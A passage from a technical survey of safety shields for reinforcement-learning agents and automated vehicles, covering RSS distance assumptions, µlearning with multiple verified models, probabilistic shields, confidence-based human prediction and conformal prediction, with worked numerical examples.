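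RSS requires less caution from the car because it assumes that pedestrians also keep within limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person standing on a residential street accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then slows at the same rate. She moves 50 centimetres, so the car only has to be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. They give a distance of roughly 15 metres for a person running at 10 kilometres per hour, although the same parameters yield only about 5. On roads with a pavement, cars have priority and a driver need not worry that someone will suddenly run into the road, but the car must still brake if a pedestrian steps out at a safe distance.

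### What the car cannot see

A limit on other people's movements is of little use if the car has not detected them. The most cautious approach is to assume that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. Then a car at a junction beside a building could never pull out, because some vehicle behind the building might be fast enough to hit it.

RSS therefore also assumes a maximum speed for hidden vehicles. Suppose a car needs 4 seconds to cross a lane and can see 60 metres along it. A hidden vehicle would have to drive faster than 54 kilometres per hour to reach the car before it has crossed. If the designer assumes that nobody exceeds 50 kilometres per hour there, the car may cross. But a driver speeding at 72 kilometres per hour would cover 80 metres in those 4 seconds, and so could start out of sight and still hit the car.

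The same reasoning is much harder to defend for a child behind a parked car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run into the road. Suppose a child appears 10 metres ahead of a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car stops after 8.5 metres. At 50, it hits the child at about 43 kilometres per hour. Many human drivers slow down beside parked cars near a school for this reason, although the assumption would let them keep their speed. The IEEE standard requires designers to consider hidden pedestrians at junctions and to set limits on how they move, which is more cautious than assuming that they stay where they are.

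On a highway, the car ahead can hide a stationary one. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop, and many people follow more closely than that. RSS lets the follower assume that the car ahead keeps a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that car instead swerves away at the last moment, the follower may crash into the stationary vehicle. Only the driver who swerved has broken a rule, and he was not part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is then unclear.

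### Rule-breakers and blocked traffic

When someone else breaks the rules, RSS requires the car to look for an evasive manoeuvre that avoids the collision without violating its duties to others. To plan one, the car assumes that the offender will keep the same acceleration or braking, and hold a constant speed once any braking has ended. This opponent is far weaker than the one in a safety game. In a simulation by Leung and colleagues, a controller that expected the other car to keep its current speed and heading collided with that car when it curved into the lane, while one that allowed for every possible path did not. An evasion rule makes a car safer but adds no guarantee that it will avoid a collision.

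The opposite complaint is that such cars will obstruct everyone else. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* says that a car prepared for the theoretical worst case would keep extremely long distances, worsen the flow of traffic and probably annoy other drivers. If cars are 5 metres long and drive at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 970 cars an hour with gaps of 69.4 metres, about 1,460 with gaps of 44.4 metres, and about 3,160 with the 17.8-metre gaps that a fast response allows.

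Changing lanes takes even more room. With gaps of 44.4 metres, a car needs that distance to both its new leader and its new follower, so it has to find about 94 metres between two cars in the next lane, including its own length. RSS already lets the car move in even if the follower then has to slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter rule, that a lane change must not affect anyone else, but rejected it because it would block traffic.

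Human drivers often keep much shorter distances, so they will cut into the gap in front of an automated car. Each cut-in creates a dangerous situation that is not the automated car's fault, and the car has to brake until the gap is long enough again, which slows the cars behind it. The designer can reduce this by assuming that the car ahead will brake more gently, which allows a shorter gap, but then one hard stop is enough to cause the crash that the gap was meant to prevent.

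## Keeping several models of the environment and discarding those refuted

A designer who cannot settle on a single limit for the leader's braking can give the shield several models. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), the agent starts with a finite set of models and takes only actions that are safe under every model still in the set. It drops a model as soon as the environment does something that the model rules out.

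Suppose a car is closing on the car ahead at 10 metres per second, and the strength of its brakes is uncertain. One model assumes that they deliver half the commanded braking, another the full amount, and a third one and a half times as much. With a command of 5 metres per second squared, the car would need 20, 10 or about 7 metres to match the other car's speed, so at first it must allow 20. It then brakes for one second with a command of 1 metre per second squared. The models predict that the closing speed will fall by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres per second. A measured fall of 1 metre per second rules out the first and third models, and from then on 10 metres is enough at the original closing speed.

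### Changing a model together with its proof

Each candidate model needs its own safety proof, from which the theorem prover derives the controller monitor and the model monitor. To avoid writing every proof from scratch, Fulton and Platzer use verification-preserving model updates. An update takes a hybrid program and its safety proof script, and returns a changed program with a safety proof script for it. Designers would normally apply updates before deployment, because computing new proofs takes too long to do while a car is moving.

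One update adds a disturbance term. Suppose that in the original model a car brakes at exactly b, so the controller keeps more than v²/(2b) between the car and an obstacle. The update changes the speed equation from v′ = a to v′ = a + d, where d can be anything between −D and D. Under full braking the car may now slow at only b − D, so the update also changes the required distance to v²/(2(b − D)) and adapts the proof. At 30 metres per second, with b = 6 and D = 1, the distance grows from 75 to 90 metres.

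Another update makes a stationary obstacle move by adding equations of motion for its position (x, y). The equations x′ = −y and y′ = x move it in a circle. (Fulton and Platzer print the second equation as y′ = −x, which traces a hyperbola, so this is probably a slip.) The controller must then stay clear of the whole circle instead of a single point, and the new proof script first shows that the obstacle never leaves the circle. A robot that cannot tell whether the object ahead is stationary or circling can keep both models.

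Another update method needs no starting model. Given recorded data and a safety condition, it searches for equations of motion that fit the data, then constructs a controller and a proof that the controller meets the condition. It works only for a class of simple linear systems.

### The µlearning loop

The algorithm that uses these models is called µlearning, short for model update learning. Like other shields, it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. It runs as follows:

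1. The loop starts with the full set of models and no previous action.
2. If the agent has already acted, the loop runs every model monitor on the previous state, the action and the current state, and deletes each model whose monitor returns false.
3. It lists the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining models accept in the current state.
4. The learning algorithm picks an action from this list.
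5. The loop stores the current state for the next comparison. The agent then carries out the action and receives a new state and a reward.
6. The learning algorithm updates its estimates, and the loop returns to step 2 until the episode ends.

Deletion comes before the choice, so the agent benefits from each observation at once.

### Why the agent stays safe

Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the agent visits is safe if the initial set of models contains an accurate one. A model is accurate if the theorem prover has verified it and it allows every behavior of the real environment, as any sound abstraction does.

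The proof is an induction over time steps. At the start, the state is safe and the accurate model is in the set. Suppose both are still true at some later step. The agent's next action has passed the controller monitors of all remaining models, including the accurate one, so the next state is safe for the same reason as in a shield with one model. The environment's response does not contradict the accurate model, so that model stays in the set. Until they are discarded, wrong models cannot make the agent unsafe, because they can only shorten the list of allowed actions.

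The accurate model is certain to stay in the set only if its monitor accepts every change the model allows. Fulton and Platzer's definition does not require this, and ModelPlex monitors can raise false alarms. In a shield with one model, a false alarm causes a needless switch to the fallback controller. In µlearning, it deletes the accurate model, so the guarantee no longer holds. ModelPlex can sometimes prove that a monitor matches its model exactly, and the theorem depends on this stronger result.

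### Experiments that eliminate models

An agent that never takes an informative action can keep wrong models indefinitely. If the car with the unknown brakes only coasts, all three models predict the same motion. Fulton and Platzer therefore add an active version of µlearning, in which each model also predicts the next state for a candidate action. At a set rate, called the elimination rate, the agent chooses a permitted action that would distinguish between models. The experiment may reduce reward but is as safe as any other permitted action.

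Fulton and Platzer prove that the probability of a wrong model remaining in the set tends to zero if every state offers an action that is safe under all models and distinguishes the wrong model from the accurate one. If this holds for every wrong model, the set shrinks to the accurate model with probability 1, because each step removes at least one wrong model with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1 and there are three wrong models, removing them takes at most 30 steps on average.

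Removing some model whenever possible is not enough, as a small counterexample in the paper shows. A controller may set x to 0 or 1, once, and x then changes at the rate F. The three models are F = 0, F = 5 and F = x, and the first is correct. If the controller sets x to 0, x stays at 0 under both F = 0 and F = x, so the experiment eliminates only F = 5. Setting x to 1 would have separated all three, but the controller cannot set x again.

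### Two simulated driving tasks

Fulton and Platzer tested µlearning on adaptive cruise control, where the true relative acceleration was the commanded one multiplied by an unknown factor p. Each of 1,000 training episodes had a random p that stayed constant for up to 100 steps. µlearning had no safety violations. It had 204 fewer crashes and earned considerably more reward than their earlier method, which relies on a single verified model.

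The experiment shows how much damage one wrong model can do, but it provides little evidence about uncooperative drivers. The factor p describes how the car responds to its own commands, and, as in the earlier cruise control test, the lead car could not choose its own actions. The candidate values were also meant to include the true one, as the theorem requires.

In the second task, a car had to cross an intersection with another car in it and then pass a crosswalk, where a pedestrian either kept walking along the sidewalk or stepped into the road somewhere within the crosswalk. Each part of the task had its own models, and the program restored the full set whenever the car finished a part. Restoring the models preserves the guarantee only if every state in which one part can end is a safe starting state for the next. Fulton and Platzer give no crash or reward figures for this task.

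Both tasks ran in simulation, with continuous motion divided into discrete steps. Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors by hand from ModelPlex's output into Python, although a verified compilation method already existed. No proof rules out a mistake in that translation, so the experiments test the algorithm rather than a verified system.

### What the theorem takes for granted

If no model in the set is accurate, the agent may rely on a wrong one that observations have not yet contradicted, or observations may rule out every model. Read literally, the published loop switches the shield off in the second case, because it lists the actions allowed under all remaining models, and when no models remain, that includes every action. A designer could have a fallback controller take over instead, but no proof based on the refuted models would cover what happens next.

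The theorem also assumes that some action is always safe under all remaining models. Each proof guarantees a safe action under its own model, but these actions may differ. Suppose the steering of the toy car mentioned earlier is either normal or permanently reversed. If a wall on one side is too close for the car to brake in time, a turn that avoids the wall under one model hits it under the other. A small turn of the wheel farther from the wall would have shown which model was correct. To be sure of a common safe action, the designer would have to solve a larger game in which the opponent secretly picks one of the models at the start. In cruise control the problem does not arise, because braking is safe under every model.

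Deleted models never return, so the environment must not change in a way that makes one of them right again. For example, a car that deletes its model for ice on a dry road will lack that model when it reaches a frozen bridge. Restoring the full set of models helps only if the car is in a state that is safe under all of them. In the earlier example, the car deleted the weak-brakes model and could then follow at 10 metres. If its brakes overheat and that model is restored, the car needs a gap of 20 metres but is following at 10.

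### A driver who behaves well for now

A person can time his moves to take advantage of a model that a car has discarded, whereas ice forms regardless of which models the car keeps. Suppose a designer includes two models of the car ahead, one in which it never brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared and one in which it never brakes harder than 8. For the cars at 20 metres per second with a one-second response, these limits required gaps of 29.4 and 44.4 metres respectively. The shield starts with the longer gap because it must satisfy both models.

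If the leader brakes at 3 m/s², both models allow it and neither is discarded. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the model with a limit of 5 is discarded and the required gap remains 44.4 metres. No observation of the leader can reduce the gap to 29.4 metres, because any braking that contradicts the limit of 8 also contradicts the limit of 5. Even ten years of gentle braking would not refute the model that allows hard braking.

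The same holds whenever one model allows everything another allows and more. The more pessimistic model determines which actions are safe, and good behaviour by the other actor never refutes it. The convergence theorem does not help, because no action by the agent will distinguish the two models while the other actor behaves well. The approach works for the brakes because each model makes a definite prediction. A model of a worst-case opponent does not, so a shield built from a set of models that includes one is no more permissive than a shield built for that opponent alone.

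The designer could leave out the worst case and include only models with definite predictions. In one model, the leader might brake hard whenever someone follows within 30 metres, and in another it might never brake hard. A minute at 25 metres without hard braking refutes the first model, leaving only the second, so the shield lets the car stay close. A leader who wants a collision for the insurance money can wait out that minute and then brake hard. This refutes the second model too, but by then the gap may be too short.

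The crosswalk is a milder case. A pedestrian who walks past the far edge without stepping into the road refutes the model in which she crosses there, so the shield discards it. If she then turns round, the car no longer has the model it needs.

### Inferring whether an intruder will cooperate

A designer who still wants to treat past good behaviour as evidence of future good behaviour has to assume that the two are statistically linked. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which Platzer co-authored, builds such a link into a successor to µlearning. The new method replaces µlearning's finite set of models with one verified model that contains unknown quantities, and tightens the bounds on these quantities as measurements arrive.

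In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. Under the strongest braking command, B, the train decelerates by at least θB − φ, calculated with the lowest possible θ and the highest possible φ. If B is 4 metres per second squared, θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.5, the minimum deceleration is 2.7 metres per second squared, and a train travelling at 20 metres per second needs up to 74 metres to stop. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ is at most 0.1, it needs at most 54 metres.

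µlearning has no statistical treatment of measurement noise, so a noisy reading could delete the accurate model. Feng and colleagues average noisy readings and accept a small probability that a bound is wrong. These probabilities use up a fixed safety budget ε, and the train stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The agent may not choose readings by their value, since it could then keep only those that make the brakes look good.

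In all four of Feng and colleagues' case studies, the shielded agents never crashed at the standard budgets and earned more than agents whose shield did not adapt. The budget has to be small, though. In one train experiment, they raised it to 0.1 per episode, and the agent crashed about 124 times during training, compared with about 94 for an agent without a shield.

In one of the case studies, the other actor is an intruding aircraft that will meet the agent's aircraft in 40 seconds. The intruder may or may not follow the rules of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, and if it does not, the shield must treat it as an adversary. A radio call gives evidence after 5 seconds, and the intruder's flight path gives more after 10. Feng and colleagues assume that each piece of evidence wrongly identifies a non-compliant aircraft as compliant once in 10,000 cases. The permitted risk is one in ten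 million per encounter, so the agent needs both pieces, which together are wrong once in a hundred million cases if they are independent. If the agent identifies the intruder as compliant, it can make a gentler avoidance manoeuvre.

This gets around the limit by assuming that the intruder's behavior stays the same. In the simulation, the intruder picks one acceleration and keeps it for the whole encounter, so its first ten seconds are enough to predict the rest. A pilot who meant to cause a collision would answer the radio and fly correctly until the evidence had been collected, so both tests would miss him every time. The assumption is fairly reasonable in aviation, because nearly every pilot also wants to avoid a collision, but it would be much harder to defend for drivers competing for a gap in traffic.

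### Learning the model from scratch

Both methods need an expert to write down models in advance. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs no such models. The program stores the agent's experience as a tree of moves and outcomes, then turns the tree into an automaton by merging branches that seem to lead to the same situation. It solves the safety game on this automaton and repeats the process as new data arrive. Merging lets the shield block an action the agent has never tried in its current situation, if that action did harm in a similar one. Merging too readily would make the shield block harmless actions, so the program merges two situations only if a long enough sequence of events is the same in both.

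Dynamic shielding forbids nothing at first and adds restrictions after accidents, whereas µlearning starts strict and loosens. Waga and colleagues treat every untried move as safe, because the agent could not explore otherwise. The shield guarantees safety only once the learned automaton allows everything the real system can do. They also assume that the moves of the agent and the environment together determine the outcome.

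In seven simulated tasks, dynamic shielding led to fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour than learning without a shield or using an earlier method for unknown environments. In a car racing game, the number fell by about 77 per cent compared with no shield. The benefit was much smaller on a 5×5 grid with a second robot that moved at random, where the number fell from about 6,996 to 5,623. The finished controller for that task was safe in 73 per cent of test episodes, compared with 80 per cent for one trained without a shield. An opponent that planned its moves would be even harder to guard against, because the shield treats any attack it has not yet recorded as harmless.

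More recent methods also learn from data but estimate quantities instead of deleting models. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) infer hidden properties such as friction while the agent runs, and allow a margin for prediction errors. Because their method discards nothing, its estimate can in principle change back when the road's friction does. But their theorem concerns the average rate of safety costs and does not rule out every violation.

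Other shields learn transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each estimate is a range of probabilities, and with too little data the ranges are so wide that no shield can meet the required level of safety. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the first update usually changes the shield most, and advises against trying to learn every transition precisely, because exploring rarely visited ones is risky. Active µlearning avoids this risk as long as its set contains an accurate model, because it experiments only with actions that are safe under every remaining model.

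## Relaxing the shield with predictions of other actors

Most people don't want to collide with a robot, and a shield that treats them all as attackers may leave the robot nothing useful to do. A shield can use evidence of how people usually behave if its adversary model assigns probabilities to their moves instead of only listing the possible ones. For example, a driver who has braked gently for ten years could still brake hard, but his record is good evidence that he rarely does.

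*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small drone that flies at up to 0.25 metres per second in a room 3.66 metres square, where a person walks at about 1 metre per second. The drone must stay out of a 30-centimetre square around the person at any height. A person who tried to catch the drone always could, so no worst-case shield exists. But people are usually just walking somewhere, and a drone that predicts where they are going can fly around them.

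### How a probabilistic shield measures risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, used the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze as he collects dots. They first watched each ghost in small mazes and counted its moves, grouped by roughly where the player was, such as near and to the north. If a ghost at a junction went north in 70 of 100 such cases, they gave that move a probability of 70 per cent.

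In this model the ghosts no longer choose anything. Chance moves them, so the game becomes an MDP in which only the player decides. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for a model, then finds the risk v(a) that a ghost catches the player within ten steps of action a, assuming the safest possible play afterwards. With v* as the lowest risk of any available action, the shield permits a if

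δ · v(a) ≤ v*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 2 per cent and δ is 0.5, the shield permits risks of up to 4 per cent. With δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits everything. Because the rule compares actions with one another, at least one action is always left, even where all of them are dangerous. Jansen and colleagues also lower δ for a while when the player stops making progress.

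The safety model can ignore the dots, which cuts one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². That is still too many to check at once, so the program checks one position at a time, looks only ten steps ahead, and computes the risk from each ghost separately before combining the results. Computing the risks separately can miss a trap. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, the player can run from either ghost alone, so both risks may be low even though he has no way out.

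Over 300 training games, the shield had these effects:

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

According to Jansen and colleagues, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to stop three or four ghosts from encircling the player. In the largest maze, the shielded player still scored far more before the ghosts caught him. The shield for that maze took about five and a half hours to compute on a single processor core.

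In a second task, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse where other forklifts were working. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was densest. The share of training episodes that succeeded rose from 16 per cent without a shield to 31 per cent with two shielded crossings and 71 per cent with eight.

### Why small risks add up

Even if the risk of each action is limited, the risk over a whole run can be high. If each step carries a 1 per cent risk of a violation, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of 100-step runs end without one. The δ rule allows this because it computes the risk of each action assuming the agent will act cautiously afterwards, but then permits another risky action at the next step.

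Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example of a route with three stretches, the last of which carries an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. On each of the first two, the agent can choose between a safe path and a path with a 10 per cent risk. If the limit for the whole route is 20 per cent, the agent may take one risky path, for a total risk of 19 per cent, but not both, for a total of 27.1 per cent. Whether the risky path on the second stretch is acceptable therefore depends on the agent's choice on the first, which a shield that considers only the current state cannot take into account.

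A short lookahead causes a similar problem. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested an agent that chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of its episodes ended in a violation. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead or more, the agent took the safe road and had no violations.

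### Guaranteeing a limit on total risk

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep total risk below a limit and permit every policy that respects the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room, where it can stop safely or drive on and crash. The limit on the crash probability is 50 per cent. Driving on only in the left room respects the limit, and so does driving on only in the right room. A shield that permits both policies must allow driving on in both rooms, so it also permits the robot to always drive on, which makes a crash certain. If the shield forbids driving on in at least one room, it blocks a policy that respects the limit.

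For every limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, the problem arises in some MDP. It disappears at a limit of zero, where the worst-case shield is both safe and maximally permissive. Whether the agent meets a probabilistic limit depends on what it might have done in all possible runs, but a shield observes only one run.

A shield must therefore make an assumption about the runs it does not observe. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent acts as carefully as possible in those runs. In the example, it lets the robot drive on in both rooms, because each room accounts for only half the probability. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other room and forbids driving on in both. This keeps the risk below the limit, but in their experiments the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield.

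A better compromise is what Heck and colleagues call a saturated shield, which is safe but would become unsafe if it permitted any further policy. In the example, one saturated shield lets the robot drive on only in the left room. To approach such a shield, they start with one that permits only the safest actions and add each proposed choice if the worst policy the enlarged shield allows still respects the limit. The proposals can come from old records or from the agent while it operates. In the second case, the shield may change only between episodes. Otherwise it could permit driving on in whichever room the robot was in, and the robot could again drive on in both.

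They measured permissiveness as the share of an agent's proposed actions that the shield let through. One agent, which cared only about reward, delivered packages with a simulated drone under a crash limit of 20 per cent:

| Shield | Actions permitted | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24.0% |
| Worst-case | 20.7% | 0% |
| Threshold on each step | 100% | 24.0% |
| Saturating, built during operation | 53.8% | 16.0% |
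| Saturating, built from records | 65.6% | 20.0% |

With a limit of 5 per cent, the gain was much smaller. The shield built from records permitted 25.9 per cent of actions, against 20.7 per cent for the worst-case shield. The new shields also use more memory, up to about 430 megabytes in these tests. These shields are hard to use among people mainly because Heck and colleagues assume a fully known MDP, so for a junction the designer would need the exact probability of everything the other drivers might do.

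### Learning the probabilities during operation

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires less prior knowledge. The designer specifies only which transitions are possible, and the program estimates their probabilities by counting. Because a small sample can mislead, it can also compute a confidence interval around each estimate. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability lies within

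√( ln(2/p) / (2n) )

of the observed share with confidence 1 − p after n observations. Suppose drivers pulled out in front of a robot in 10 of 100 cases. At 99 per cent confidence, the interval reaches 16 percentage points either side, so the true probability could be anything up to 26 per cent. After 1,000 of 10,000 cases, it is between 8.4 and 11.6 per cent.

A robust shield uses the worst values in the intervals, and an optimistic shield uses the best. If the risk of an action is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic one permits it. In the experiments, the program recomputed the shield every 1,000 episodes by default. A strict shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax it, so during training the agent took a random action 5 per cent of the time, even if the shield forbade it. The shield therefore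 does not fully protect the agent while it is learning.

One task rewarded the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in, with a risk limit of 5 per cent over the next 100 steps. The unshielded agent earned an average reward of 30.35, but its final policy failed in 99.2 per cent of episodes. The standard adaptive shield cut failures to about 4 per cent and the reward to 8.27. A shield given the true probabilities had a similar failure rate, 4.5 per cent, but a reward of 19.86, so uncertainty about the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half.

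The standard version uses intervals that adjust quickly but have no statistical guarantee. With intervals that have this guarantee, the agent never failed in this task, but its reward was −2.56.

Only one of the five tasks had another moving actor, an aircraft that changed altitude at random. In that task the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, above the 5 per cent limit. Learning how the aircraft moved took more data than learning about stationary hazards, and often no action met the limit, so the shield had to permit the actions closest in risk to the safest one available. Updating the shield every 250 episodes raised the failure rate to 12.9 per cent, and updating it every 2,000 lowered the rate to 7.0 per cent. The method assumes that the true probabilities never change, which suits an aircraft that moves at random better than one whose pilot reacts.

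### Losing confidence in a prediction

Counting is slow, but a person can stop behaving as predicted within a second. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimate how far to trust the prediction at each moment. Their drone predicts that a person in state x will take action u with probability

P(u | x) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′)),

where the sum runs over all possible actions u′, and Q is higher the more directly an action leads to the person's presumed goal. With a large β, the prediction is that she will walk almost straight there. With β at zero, every direction is equally likely. Psychologists read β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it as the drone's confidence in its own model.

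The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every step the person takes. Suppose there are only two values, high and low confidence, and four directions. Under high confidence, the person steps towards the goal with probability 94 per cent and in each other direction with 2 per cent. Under low confidence, each direction has 25 per cent. The drone starts with equal belief in both values. If she then steps sideways, which is 12.5 times more likely under low confidence, the probability of high confidence drops from 50 to about 7 per cent. The predicted chance that her next step is towards the goal falls from about 60 to 30 per cent, and the drone leaves her more room on all sides. Old observations gradually lose weight, so the probability of high confidence can rise again.

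To test this, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying through them. In some walks, people went around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about. There, the drone with adjustable confidence almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than drones whose confidence was fixed high or low. In other walks, people walked to a goal missing from the model, and the adjustable drone arrived several seconds sooner while keeping about the same distance from them.

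The recorded people could not respond to the drone, and the method assumes that they never do. The drone also rejects a path only if the collision probability at any one point along it exceeds 1 per cent. This understates the risk of the whole path for the same reason that a limit on each step does, but less severely, because a person's positions at successive moments are closely related. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic and rely on the drone replanning as new predictions arrive.

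### Updating reachable sets

A car's confidence in its prediction of another driver can also determine how far it assumes the driver might deviate from that prediction. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) compute the set of states the other car could reach within three seconds, and their car keeps out of it. Earlier methods, including one by Tian, Sun and colleagues (2022), computed a few such sets in advance for different levels of confidence and switched between them. Nakamura and Bansal instead train a neural network that returns the set for any level in under 4 milliseconds.

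The predictor gives a mean and variance for the other driver's steering and acceleration. When the driver does something to which the predictor assigned a low probability, the confidence value falls from 1 towards a minimum of 0.03. Dividing the variance by this value can increase the standard deviation almost sixfold. Fixed limits, such as an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, cap the result.

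They tested this on two recorded traffic scenes in which a driver did something rare. In one, a car started a U-turn from the rightmost lane as the automated car approached at 21 metres per second. With adjustable confidence, the automated car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped by braking at 4.2 metres per second squared. With the raw prediction, it detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed despite full braking. In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign, and the automated car detected the danger at 48 metres with adjustable confidence and at 6 metres with the raw prediction.

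Nakamura and Bansal picked these scenes because the predictor was likely to fail in them, and tuned the minimum confidence by hand until both ended safely. They also keep only the central 7.5 per cent of the predicted distribution for each control. Even at minimum confidence, this range extends only about half of one original standard deviation either side of the mean. The other driver may hold the most extreme of these controls for the full three seconds, which widens the set, but it still does not cover everything he could do. An earlier paper on the same kind of network, *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022), gives no formal safety guarantee for the learned sets.

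### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Seo and Bajcsy used to limit the opponent of their robot arm, can also replace hand-tuned margins around people. The designer records the predictor's errors on a set of cases, picks a distance that most of them did not exceed, and widens the forbidden region around each new prediction by that distance.

Suppose a robot predicts where a person will be in two seconds, and nine recorded walks gave errors of 10, 15, 20, 22, 25, 30, 40, 55 and 90 centimetres. The designer wants a region that contains the person with at least 80 per cent probability. With n recorded errors and a permitted miss rate α, the designer sorts the errors and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounding the position up if necessary. Here n is 9 and α is 0.2, which gives the eighth error, 55 centimetres. If the robot must keep its centre at least 50 centimetres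 from the person's, its centre must stay outside a circle with a radius of 105 centimetres around the predicted position.

This works because the tenth walk is equally likely to have the smallest error, the largest or any rank between. In eight of ten cases its error is among the eight smallest of the ten, so it does not exceed 55 centimetres. For 90 per cent coverage the designer must use the largest recorded error, 90 centimetres, and 95 per cent coverage requires at least 19 recorded walks. The argument holds for any predictor, though a bad one gives a large circle. The recorded walks must be different from those used to train the predictor, since its errors on training data would be too small.

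*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) builds such regions into a robot's planner. To limit the risk over the whole path, it divides the permitted miss rate among the time steps. If the limit is 5 per cent over 20 steps, each step's region may miss in only 0.25 per cent of cases, and guaranteeing that rate takes at least 399 recordings. This keeps the misses from adding up past the limit, as they can with step-by-step thresholds, but the paper notes that it may make the regions larger than necessary.

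The probability is also an average over the randomness of both the recorded data and the new case, as *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) explains. If one person in ten is a child, a region with 90 per cent coverage could contain every adult and miss every child.

### When people respond to the robot

The ranking argument requires the new walk to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that reordering the walks would not change their joint probability. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to a robot's learned world model, supports this assumption by collecting calibration data from runs with varied starting points and goals. However, varying the runs does not ensure exchangeability if people adapt to what the robot does.

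Suppose the nine walks were recorded near a robot that kept 2 metres away from everyone. People ignored it and walked straight on, so the prediction errors were small. With a forbidden circle of 105 centimetres, the robot passes much closer and people stop or step aside, so the old errors no longer describe their behaviour. If the designer records new walks, the circle grows and the robot keeps farther away, which changes people's behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

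Its solution is to change the robot's policy in stages. At each stage, it bounds how much the change can alter people's behaviour and enlarges the region accordingly. This gives a guarantee for each whole episode, and the paper states conditions under which the process converges. But the guarantee depends on the bound, so the designer must again make an assumption about how people respond.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) uses a simulator instead. The robot makes a plan, simulates how a crowd would react to it, recalibrates its prediction regions on the simulated walks and plans again. This accounts for reactions that the simulator reproduces, but real pedestrians may react differently.

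Other methods adjust the regions while the robot is running. A simple version widens the circle by 9 centimetres whenever the person ends up outside it and narrows it by 1 centimetre whenever she ends up inside. If the prediction error has a limit, the circle cannot keep growing, so over a long run she must end up inside about nine times for each time she ends up outside. The miss rate approaches 10 per cent even if people change their habits or respond to the robot.

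The misses can be concentrated in one period without changing the average. If a robot spends nine-tenths of its time in an empty hall and the rest in a crowd, its regions could be right throughout the hall and wrong throughout the crowd, and the miss rate would still be 10 per cent. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* criticises adaptive methods for giving guarantees that hold only on average over time, and *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* objects that these methods need an impractical amount of interaction with people before the guarantee takes effect.

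Adaptive methods also need feedback on whether each prediction was right. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends them to robots that receive this feedback only some of the time. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that researchers had used one of the more stable variants only where decisions do not affect later data. That condition rules out robots that people can see and respond to. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) adds a fallback controller for situations unlike those in its data.

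## Does restricting the agent's actions help or hurt learning?

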